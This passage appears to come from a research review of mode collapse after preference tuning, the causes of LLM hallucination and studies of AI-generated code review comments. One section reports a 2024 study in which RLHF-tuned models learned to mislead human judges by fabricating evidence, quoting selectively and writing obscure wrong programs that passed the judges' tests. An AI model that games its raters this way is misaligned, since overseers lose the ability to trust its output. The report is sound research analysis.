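GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a model that had reached the optimum would not be expected to give the second answer even once in a lifetime of sampling. The score gap of 0.1 may also not reflect any real difference in quality. Jiang and colleagues had found that automated scores match people's judgements less well when the answers are about equally good, and in those cases the exponential turns a small scoring error into near certainty.

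*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes the opposite, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer that was possible at the start keeps a probability above zero. That is correct, but a probability above zero can still be so small that a second answer will almost never appear, as with odds of 10⁴³ to 1.

The other case in the paper is equal rewards. In training on mathematics or programming, a checker often gives 1 to any correct answer and 0 to any wrong one. The exponential is then 1 for any two correct answers, so their odds don't change. Suppose the starting model writes the comment about the log 45% of the time, the one about the return type 5%, and worthless comments the other 50%. If both good comments earn a reward of 1, worthless ones earn 0 and β is 0.1, the worthless comments all but disappear. The good ones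 end at 90% and 10%, still nine to one. Lowering β further doesn't help, because β doesn't affect the ratio between answers with equal rewards.

This explains why tuning does not promote rare good answers, but not why good answers would become less varied, since at the optimum their relative probabilities are the same as in the starting model. Under the formula, variety falls only if good answers receive unequal rewards, whether from real differences in quality, errors in the scoring model or a preference for familiar text.

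Training can narrow a model's answers more than the objective's optimum would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to produce a random whole number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. With the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the runs, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. Because the rewards were equal, the trained model should have kept using both numbers, unless the starting model almost never wrote 2.

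Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason. During training, the model learns from answers it has just produced, so common answers get more practice. In their simplified setting, with p_i and p_j as the current probabilities of two answers, the logarithm of p_i/p_j changes at the rate

p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j,

where a_i and a_j are the amounts by which each answer's reward exceeds the current average. Two equally good answers have the same a, so one at 60% gets one and a half times the push of one at 40%, and its lead grows. The authors call collapse inevitable under this objective. For equally good answers, though, the push fades as the model stops giving bad ones, because the good answers then barely beat the average. How far the leader gets therefore depends on how long training goes on. Their analysis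 also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the other way.

### Rescaling the rewards

If a narrow target is the problem, a different reward can set a wider one. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one that the starting model finds most likely, the anchor z. Bad answers keep their rewards, and every good answer y gets

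r(z) + β · ( log p₀(z) − log p₀(y) ).

The rarer a good answer was at the start, the larger its bonus. In the example with 45% and 5%, the comment about the log is the anchor. With β at 0.1, the comment about the return type gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22. This exactly offsets its ninefold disadvantage, so the two comments are equally likely at the optimum.

In Zhang and colleagues' terms, MARA sets the typicality weight α to −β among good answers, so the power 1 + α/β is zero and the distribution over those answers is flat. Because every good answer starts from the anchor's reward, a rater's preference for familiar text no longer favors one good answer over another, though it can still affect which answers pass the threshold.

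On the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers about equally often. A more realistic test used Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, on real chatbot queries. GRPO and RLOO in the table below are standard reinforcement learning methods, and the two MARA rows differ in the direction of the KL divergence.

| Training | Reward from a separate scoring model | Variety of phrases | Variety by embeddings | Distinct answers |
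|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL (the usual direction, as in J(p) above) | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored higher on reward and variety of phrasing. It also gave somewhat more distinct answers, though the differences are not large compared with standard errors of about 0.25. Embedding-based variety, the measure closest to meaning, did not improve, and every tuned version scored below the untuned model on it. This may be because MARA evens out the probabilities of texts rather than meanings. Ten wordings of one point count as ten good answers, so a model can satisfy the objective by rephrasing.

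The researchers also used MARA to train models that design drug molecules. In one task, the MARA-trained models produced 1,796 distinct molecules above the stricter quality threshold, compared with 1,614 for the standard method, but the molecules were no more varied in their broad structure.

Sinha and colleagues propose a different correction, inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the answer's share of the current batch. If six of ten comments are about the log and four about the return type, each of the six gets 1/0.6 and each of the four gets 1/0.4, so the two points receive the same total. In a poster, Sinha, Elango and Liu report 1,580 distinct molecules above the stricter threshold on the same task, against 418 for their run of the standard method. They also note that the correction cannot replace PPO, an older algorithm that relies on a second model to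 estimate rewards. Applying the correction to review comments also requires deciding which differently worded comments make the same point before counting them.

*SAGE*, also from 2026, changes the starting distribution in the penalty and leaves the reward unchanged. Where several lines of reasoning look plausible, it adjusts that distribution to encourage the less common ones.

### Training for variety directly

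Two other methods from 2026 build variety into the model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different answers under different numbered roles, which the system prompt names ("You are role 3") but does not describe. During training, the model answers each prompt once in each of six roles. Each answer is rewarded for quality and, if its quality is above a threshold, for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five, so one eccentric answer cannot earn the reward for the whole group. The researchers set the threshold for each prompt by scoring five answers from the untrained model. Further penalties discourage excessive length and switching language, two easy ways to make answers look different.

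For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with written reasoning switched off, the average distance between answers to unseen open-ended prompts rose from 0.132 to 0.482, an increase of 265%. Part of this gain came from the roles, since the trained model scored only 77% higher than the untrained model did with roles. Out of 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model gave 40 different shades, more than twice as many as before. Accuracy on seven general tests, taken without a role, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

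When the researchers removed the quality threshold and rewarded diversity alone, answers became still more varied, but accuracy in the numbered roles collapsed. The method also did little for one of the two scientific tasks, proposing a new paper from a set of earlier ones. The distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and the quality score fell from 4.25 to 3.96.

Springer and colleagues tackled the narrowing that comes from SFT. Their method, annotation-anchored training, separates what a model expresses from how it words it. During pretraining, a few short tags precede each passage and describe features such as its topic, location and characters, so the model learns to write both tags and text. During SFT, the example answers also have tags, but the model learns only from the answers, so the way it chooses tags changes little. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags and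 then a story to match.

The researchers trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters. At the largest size, the entropy of the story labels was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the tags, so the tags closed about 85% of the gap. Ordinary SFT produced a story about a young girl named Alice, while one story from the model with tags began with the tags "Baghdad" and "Mir Hussein". Average accuracy on nine standard tests was almost the same, at 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without.

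The main drawback is that a company would have to pretrain a new model, with the tags included from the start, to get the full benefit. When the researchers added the tags only at the SFT stage of a 1-billion-parameter model, entropy reached 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method. The experiments also stopped at SFT, so they don't show whether the variety would survive preference tuning.

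### What the diversity scores miss

Most of these gains are in automatic measures of variety, which can improve without the model becoming more varied in ways that readers notice. The risk is greatest when training rewards the same quantity that researchers later report. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses distances between sentence embeddings for both the reward and the headline result. A separate measure, which the researchers trained to judge whether one answer implies another, rose much less on the same prompts, from 0.400 to 0.472.

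In one of the paper's examples, the untrained model was asked to name a well-received book and answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles gave six different books, among them *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. That is the highest possible score by a count of distinct answers, but a reader would probably notice that four of the six titles contain "night".

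*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, looked for this kind of sameness in creative writing. It examined stories' emotional arcs (how the mood rises and falls) and types of opening, which scores for wording and embeddings can miss. Both stayed collapsed even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference data contains slight, unstated preferences for certain arcs and openings, which training amplifies. This is the mechanism of typicality bias acting on the whole story, so rewarding unusual words or distant topics would not correct it.

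The workshop paper covers only creative writing, but the same gap could appear in code reviews. An embedding score could rate sixteen comments on the Java diff as highly varied because they mention logging, naming, tests and timeouts, even if they all follow one pattern, such as checking each changed line on its own and never comparing the new return value with the type in the method's header. Measuring recall would reveal that pattern.

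## 2023 to 2025: why chat-tuned models invent things

A chat-tuned model can warn of SQL injection in a diff that contains no database query. Theories of mode collapse, which explain why a tuned model repeats one good comment, do not account for such inventions. The best-known explanation starts from calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

### Confidence before and after tuning

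A model is calibrated if 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Researchers often test this with multiple-choice questions, taking the probability the model gives its chosen letter as its confidence. They group the answers by confidence and compute the share of right answers in each group. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Of GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

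For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI ran this kind of test on GPT-4 before and after tuning, using part of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after tuning. But tuning did not make the model less truthful in general. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF.

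OpenAI did not separate the effects of the tuning steps. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the base, SFT and DPO versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, measuring confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its wording. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. The paper attributes the difference to DPO's lack of the training penalty used in pretraining and SFT, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), DPO again gave the worst calibration of the methods compared.

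Some of the damage to calibration can be repaired. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an average gap of 21 percentage points between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy. The researchers used a small base model to adjust GPT-4o's confidence, which cut the gap to 7 points.

Good calibration does not stop a model from inventing things. Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The model is perfectly calibrated, but when the software draws a date, the result is a definite statement that is wrong 364 times out of 365.

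### Facts that appear once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a general argument from cases like this. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The four asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The argument compares writing text with judging it. Imagine a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. A language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a text if its probability of writing that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any base model, Kalai and colleagues prove that

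err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of the test it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that passes the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often an error appears in the test and in the model's output. An error that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The judge can also wrongly reject valid texts. A calibrated model must put as much total probability below the 1/|E| threshold as real text has there. Each valid text below the threshold can take at most 1/|E| of that probability, and all valid texts together at most |V|/|E|,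 so the rest goes to errors.

If a model misjudges 10% of the test, the share of its output that is wrong is at least 20% minus the two correction terms, |V|/|E| and δ. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because every right date has 364 wrong ones. Pretraining tends to make δ small too, since a model that could predict its training text better by rescaling its probabilities would learn to do so.

A model can learn to judge spelling because spelling follows patterns, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays don't. For these facts, the paper gives a simpler rule, which is that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule builds on an estimate by Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates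 the chance that the next item will be new. Facts seen once therefore indicate how many facts are missing from the training data.

The exact version has more terms. With 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of facts seen once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With sr at 20%, m at 364 and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%. A billion examples guarantee about 19%. The plain "at least 20%" is thus an approximation for very large datasets.

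The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, and the errors in real data would make the problem worse. It also takes the division into valid and wrong texts as given. An earlier version of the theory, from 2024, didn't refer to truth at all. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a fact in that framework is whatever the source of the training documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" by producing a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks.

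Rare facts cannot be the whole explanation. Chatbots are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, yet most publications are mentioned many times, on authors' web pages and in other people's papers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, that neural networks store such facts less reliably than a database would. Rarity also doesn't explain errors in counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3, which processes tokens rather than letters, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

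Kalai and colleagues also connect hallucination with mode collapse. They cite proofs by other researchers that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

### How grading rewards a guess

The bound applies to base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because a chat-tuned model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame their persistence partly on how developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined in 2025, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will score higher on such a test than an equally knowledgeable one that declines, and developers use the scores to decide which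 version to keep.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and silence earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then scores, on average,

p − (1 − p) · L,

which is better than silence only if p is above L/(1 + L). Take a review comment with a 30% chance of being right, perhaps the warning about SQL injection:

| Cost of an error (L) | Average score for posting the comment | Confidence needed before posting |
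|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | above 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | above 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | above 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | above 90% |

When errors cost nothing, a reviewer gains by posting the comment. When an error costs 3, ten such comments earn 3 points for the three that are right and lose 21 for the seven that are wrong. (The 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version has the right figure.)

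The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined more often when the stated stakes were higher, but not often enough. With the equivalent of a 3- or 9-point penalty per error, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

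The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. It lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Once the questions included the rule, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty, including zero.

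This is good evidence that accuracy scores can favour the system that invents more, but weaker evidence that such scores caused models to invent things, because the researchers did not train any models under a different scoring rule. They also acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers.

### Answers that persuade

Preference tuning could also encourage invention more directly. If raters can't tell that an answer is wrong, training towards their approval will reward answers that merely look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while the other wrote Python programs. Judges had 3 minutes to assess an answer or 10 minutes to assess a program, which they could run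 on their own test cases.

RLHF raised the share of answers that judges approved by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the scoring model, and the share of programs by 14 points, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one scoring model and from 47% to 70% with the other. For programs, the rise was 18 points. The tuned question-answering model sometimes made up evidence or quoted the passage selectively. The tuned programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judges ran.

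The programming result depends on an unusual reward. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a scoring model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A reward based on thorough testing would probably not have had the same effect. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. The study shows that approval and correctness can diverge under ordinary RLHF, but not how far they diverge in current products.

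### Causes particular to code

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collects explanations from 60 papers. Some concern the training data, which may contain faulty code or come from a different domain than the code at hand. Exposure bias arises because a model is trained to continue text that people wrote but must later continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to more. A model with weak semantic grounding reproduces how code looks without tracking what it does. In over-generalisation, a model applies a familiar pattern to a case where it doesn't hold.

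Tuning can add to these. Gao and colleagues note that SFT shows a model which tokens to produce but gives no explicit signal about which to avoid, so it can reinforce wrong tokens that occur often in the examples. Models also have difficulty with private code because they have had little or no training on a company's internal functions.

Gao and colleagues use "hallucination" only for output that is confident and unfounded, not for ordinary mistakes. They admit that the two are hard to tell apart, since both may appear simply as wrong output. An ambiguous question can also lead to an error. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles, and nothing in the question or the answer shows the error.

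### How often models invented facts in 2026

Models have improved quickly on questions of fact. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests language models, launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A model's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At launch, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led one of the company's 2026 rankings with 33, and GPT-6 Astra led a later one with 44.

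Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, followed in October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with a net score of 54. The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a model lowers its rate by declining when it would otherwise be wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%. The published scores imply the other figures in this table, which are rounded:

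| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | v1, earlier in 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on v1.1, but when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right but also far fewer wrong. Accuracy alone would rank Claude Fable 5.1 higher, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues warned about. The hallucination rate can also mislead. On the later ranking of v1, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

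### Which causes apply to a code review

These experiments tested factual questions and programs, not review comments, so their implications for code review are inferred. A model that often hallucinates on factual questions will not necessarily invent review comments as often, because much of the evidence for a review is in its input. If a comment misstates the return type in the header of the Java diff, the model has failed to use that input rather than failed to recall a rare fact.

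Over-generalisation is a likely cause of the comment that recommends calling `isPresent()` on a string. Java lookups often return an `Optional`, and the advice would make sense for one. The model may have followed that common pattern instead of the code.

Missing context better explains the SQL warning, since the diff alone doesn't show whether the warning is correct. If the user service is private, its code probably wasn't in the training data either. Letting the reviewer open that code would supply the missing fact. It would not remove the incentive to guess when the code doesn't answer the question, and a schema that requires an answer can strengthen that incentive.

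That incentive is strongest if a developer grades the reviewer only on recall, because an extra comment can then never lower the score. Testing the reviewer on clean changes as well, as OpenAI does, adds a penalty for false alarms. Training on whether programmers accept comments carries the risk that Wen and colleagues found. A programmer with ten minutes for a pull request may accept a confidently worded warning that names a function and proposes a fix, without checking whether the fault exists.

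## 2024 to 2026: what studies of AI-written code reviews found

Most of the evidence on why models invent things comes from factual questions. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) studied how often it happens in code reviews. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, they had models write 792 review comments and classified each one by hand.

### Three small models and 264 code changes

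CodeReviewer is a public dataset of code changes from more than 1,000 GitHub projects, each change paired with a human reviewer's comment. Liu and colleagues picked 264 of the changes at random and had three models comment on each. CCT5 is a specialist model with 220 million parameters, pretrained on code changes. The other two, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, started as chat-tuned models. All three then went through SFT on about 118,000 of the dataset's changes and their comments.

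These models were small even for 2025, and the researchers left out commercial ones because of the cost. They tried models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, without further training, but rejected them because their comments shared fewer words with the human comments. Word overlap is a poor test of quality, since CCT5 had the highest overlap of all and also the highest rate of hallucination.

Two of the researchers classified the comments by working through a flowchart:

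1. Does the comment mean the same as the human reviewer's? If so, it is not a hallucination.
2. If it differs, does it obviously conflict with the code, the task or itself? If the annotators would have to check facts elsewhere to decide, they mark it "unsure".
3. If there is no conflict, is the comment informative? A comment that names no concern, such as a compliment or a general question without a reason, is "uninformative".
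4. If there is a conflict, what kind is it?

The most common kind conflicted with the code. For example, one comment recommended using `Trim()`, which removes surrounding spaces, on a line that already used it. A comment with faulty logic recommended testing that a value "is a `dict` and not a `dict`". A comment that missed the task explained which field a bug fix had replaced, but raised no concern about it. Repetitive comments copied text from the diff.

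In the study's best-known example, a change added a constant named `ORDER_PATH` with the value `"orderPath"`. CCT5 generated the comment "I think this should be orderPath instead of orderPathKey". The value was already `"orderPath"`, and `orderPathKey` appears nowhere in the change. Nearby constants had values such as `"likeKey"` and `"matchKey"`, so the model may have applied their pattern to the new line. That would be over-generalisation, which Gao and colleagues list among the causes of code hallucinations.

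| Annotators' decision | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the human comment | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Different but informative | 9.5% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Uninformative | 20.1% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Unsure | 22.0% | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| **Hallucination, all types** | **47.0%** | **46.2%** | **42.8%** |
| – conflicts with the code | 26.5% | 23.9% | 24.6% |
| – misses the task | 0.8% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
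| – faulty logic | 14.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| – repeats the input | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| – other | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The paper's summary rounds the totals up to "approximately 50%". Only about one comment in ten was both informative and free of obvious conflict. When the researchers trained the same models to write commit messages, which describe a change rather than criticise it, 14% to 22% of the messages were hallucinations. The researchers suggest that reviewing is harder because a reviewer has to identify problems that the diff doesn't state.

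The totals depend on what counts as a hallucination. A comment that accurately describes a bug fix is useless as a review, but it states nothing false. Without the comments that missed the task or repeated the input, the rates are 42.0% for CCT5, 28.8% for Llama 3.1 and 26.9% for Qwen2.5. A stricter test, such as Tantithamthavorn and colleagues', raises the rates. Under that test, the warning about SQL injection is a hallucination, whereas Liu and colleagues' annotators would probably mark it "unsure". If every unsure comment counted as a hallucination, the rates would be 69% for CCT5 and about 87% for the other two.

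That is an upper limit, because the annotators had several reasons for being unsure. Some comments made claims about things outside the diff, such as the default value of a setting. Others didn't make clear which line they meant, or were too vague or badly phrased to understand. Sometimes the human comment used for comparison was unclear. Liu and colleagues don't give a count for each reason, so the number of ambiguous comments is unknown, but the class as a whole is large, and for the two larger models it was about as common as hallucination.

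The categories were also hard to apply. In a second practice round, the annotators' agreement on review comments had a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed and resolved their differences before dividing up the remaining comments. The study also tested automatic measures for detecting the hallucinations, but used alone, each did little better than guessing.

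### Generic comments in ChatGPT's reviews

Of Liu and colleagues' classes, "uninformative" is the closest to generic comments, and only CCT5 produced many comments of that kind. A general chat model produced more generic comments than Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5 had. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) compared human reviewers with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, on 179 pull requests to Java and Python projects in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*. They gave the model a file and its diff, and asked it to list any issues briefly or answer "none".

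The model made 1,290 comments, about seven per review. Human reviewers had made 447 suggestions on the same pull requests, and the model fully matched 45 of them (10%). The total rises to 103 (23%) with partial matches, such as when the model found the same problem but proposed a different solution.

Of the model's comments, 1,189 matched no human comment. That doesn't make them wrong, since human reviewers miss things too. The researchers therefore judged a random sample of 292:

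| Judgement | Comments | Share of those judged |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 43% |
| Not meaningful | 68 | 25% |
| Generic: asks the developer to double-check the change | 34 | 13% |
| Generic: asks whether more changes are needed | 44 | 16% |
| Generic: summarises the change | 8 | 3% |
| Not judged, for lack of knowledge about the project | 23 | – |

Some of the meaningful comments were good. In one pull request, the code was supposed to shorten two long strings but stored the second shortened string under the first one's name. GPT-4 Turbo noticed the mistake, which the human reviewer had missed. In another, the model pointed out that the code logged a warning but not the exception. That comment is almost the same as the good one about `e` in the Java diff.

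Other comments were false. The model wrote that a method named `doSaveDevice` already had the annotation `@Transactional`, which makes a group of database operations succeed or fail together, but it didn't. It also wrote that two new log messages would duplicate each other, although they were in opposite branches of an `if` statement and could never both appear. The study doesn't report a separate rate for invented facts. A comment can be "not meaningful" because it is false or merely irrelevant, so 25% isn't a hallucination rate.

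The researchers had planned to sort comments only into meaningful and not meaningful. After 30 comments they added the generic categories, because many comments weren't wrong but gave the developer nothing specific to do. Such comments can also raise a reviewer's measured precision, because a request to make sure that error handling is adequate can count as correct on almost any change.

Crupi and colleagues also tested the model with more context on 155 of the pull requests, giving it the title and description, every changed file and as many imported files as would fit. Full matches with human comments fell to 4%, and the share of pull requests in which the model found nothing to criticise rose from 4% to 56%. Among the unmatched comments that the researchers could judge, the generic share fell from 32% to 21%, but the share that was not meaningful rose from 25% to 48%. These results are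 evidence against simply filling the prompt with code, at least for a model of that age, but they don't show how a newer model would perform if it could choose which files to open.

Developers at Ericsson, the telecoms company, had similar complaints about a tool built in-house. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer for Java code based on small open models such as Llama 2 and Code Llama. In one survey, eight experienced developers assessed its reviews of ten methods. The researchers counted six positive responses, eight neutral and ten negative. Complaints included wrong variable types and parameters, and reviews that were irrelevant or too long.

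Nine developers then used the tool in their daily work for fifteen days. Four said it saved them time. When asked what was lacking in unsatisfactory reviews, four said the review sometimes just explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas, and two said it was factually wrong. The first complaint came up even though one of the tool's prompts had told the model not to describe what the code does. The survey was tiny, and the people who ran it had built the tool. Still, seven of the nine chose a complaint other than factual error, so measuring only hallucination would miss most of what bothered these developers.

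### Comments phrased as questions

A reviewer can also avoid a definite claim by asking a question. In *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators*, Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh (2025) compared human and model comments on the same Java code from Gerrit, an open-source code review system. The human comments were posted between 2018 and 2023. The table gives the share of comments that contained a question.

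| Reviewer | Comments with a question |
|---|---|
| Humans | 39.9% |
| DBRX (general model, 2024) | 65.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters (general model, 2023) | 47.7% |
| Three tools trained specifically for code review (median) | 15.6% |

The prompt may partly explain the figures for the general models. It included two example comments, one a question and the other a statement, and a model that copied this mix would ask questions about half the time.

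What the questions were for matters more than how many there were. The researchers classified samples of questions by purpose, this time with GPT-4 Turbo in place of DBRX:

| Purpose of the question | Humans | Code review tools | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a change | 63% | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| Request information | 23% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
| Raise a hypothetical case | 5% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
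| Make a rhetorical point | 9% | 3% | 0% | 2% |

Human reviewers mostly used questions as polite suggestions. One asked whether a particular call to `list.sort` would work, which gave the author an alternative to accept or reject. On the same change, one of the specialised tools called the code "a bit confusing" and asked whether it worked for a single key. Between 14% and 22% of the models' questions were about the purpose of a change, compared with 2% of the human questions. Human reviewers of Gerrit often know the project well enough not to need to ask.

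A question is useful if its answer could change the code and the author can tell what prompted the question. On the Java diff, "Does `handle` still return `Result`, now that this line returns a future?" points to two lines that may conflict. It makes the same point as a direct statement but allows that the author may have changed the declaration elsewhere. A good hypothetical question can be useful too. One Gerrit reviewer asked whether the program should reload plugins in a particular order if one depended on another, a case the author may not have considered.

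The review comment "Have you considered the implications of making this asynchronous?" doesn't identify any implications. The code's author can answer "yes" and change nothing, or spend an hour looking for a problem the reviewer never identified. Such a question can't be false, so a test that checks only for false claims won't penalise it.

The SQL warning falls between these cases. Asking "Does `getUserAsync` keep user text out of its database commands?" would be more honest than asserting a vulnerability, but the developer would still have to do the same work. A reviewer that can open the user service should read it before asking. Otherwise the question is worth posting only if the risk justifies the developer's time.

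*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source GitHub projects, up to November 2025. It compared human reviewers with 16 AI tools, including GitHub Copilot and CodeRabbit. On code written by people, about 43% of human comments contained a question, close to the Gerrit figure, but only about 4% of AI comments did. Almost 88% of the AI comments pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without including a question, compared with 31% of human comments.

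This is partly an improvement, because definite claims are easier to check than vague questions. But developers adopted only 16.6% of the replacement code the AI tools suggested, compared with 56.5% of the code human reviewers suggested. Adoption is a rough guide to quality, since developers ignore some good advice and the tools suggested replacement code far more often than people did. More than 85% of the conversations started by an AI tool ended with its first comment, so usually nobody recorded why the author had ignored the comment.

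### Judging refactored code

Some review questions have no factual answer, such as whether a change makes code easier to read. Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026), in *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, tested how ChatGPT 5-mini and Llama 4 Scout judge refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. They showed each model 146 pairs of Java code, before and after a refactoring that human reviewers had approved, and asked which version was better. ChatGPT 5-mini agreed with the humans 91.8% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 82.9%.

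These figures are less impressive than they look because the refactored version was the expected answer for every pair, and the prompt always labelled it `code_2`. A program that always answered `code_2` would have scored 100%. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.73 for agreement between the two models, but the kappa calculated from its own counts is about 0.1. The models gave the same answer in 115 of 146 cases, but they both chose `code_2` so often that they would have agreed in about 112 by chance.

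At least one model disagreed with the humans on 33 pairs. Amorim and colleagues attributed 13 of these disagreements to missing context, 10 to over-generalisation, 8 to a preference for tidy style and 2 to misreading the prompt. In one case, a developer had moved repeated checks into a new method, and ChatGPT 5-mini preferred the old code because the new method "may lose functionality". The comment is ambiguous because it is hedged and doesn't specify what would be lost, and ungrounded because the code doesn't support it.

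### Newer review tools

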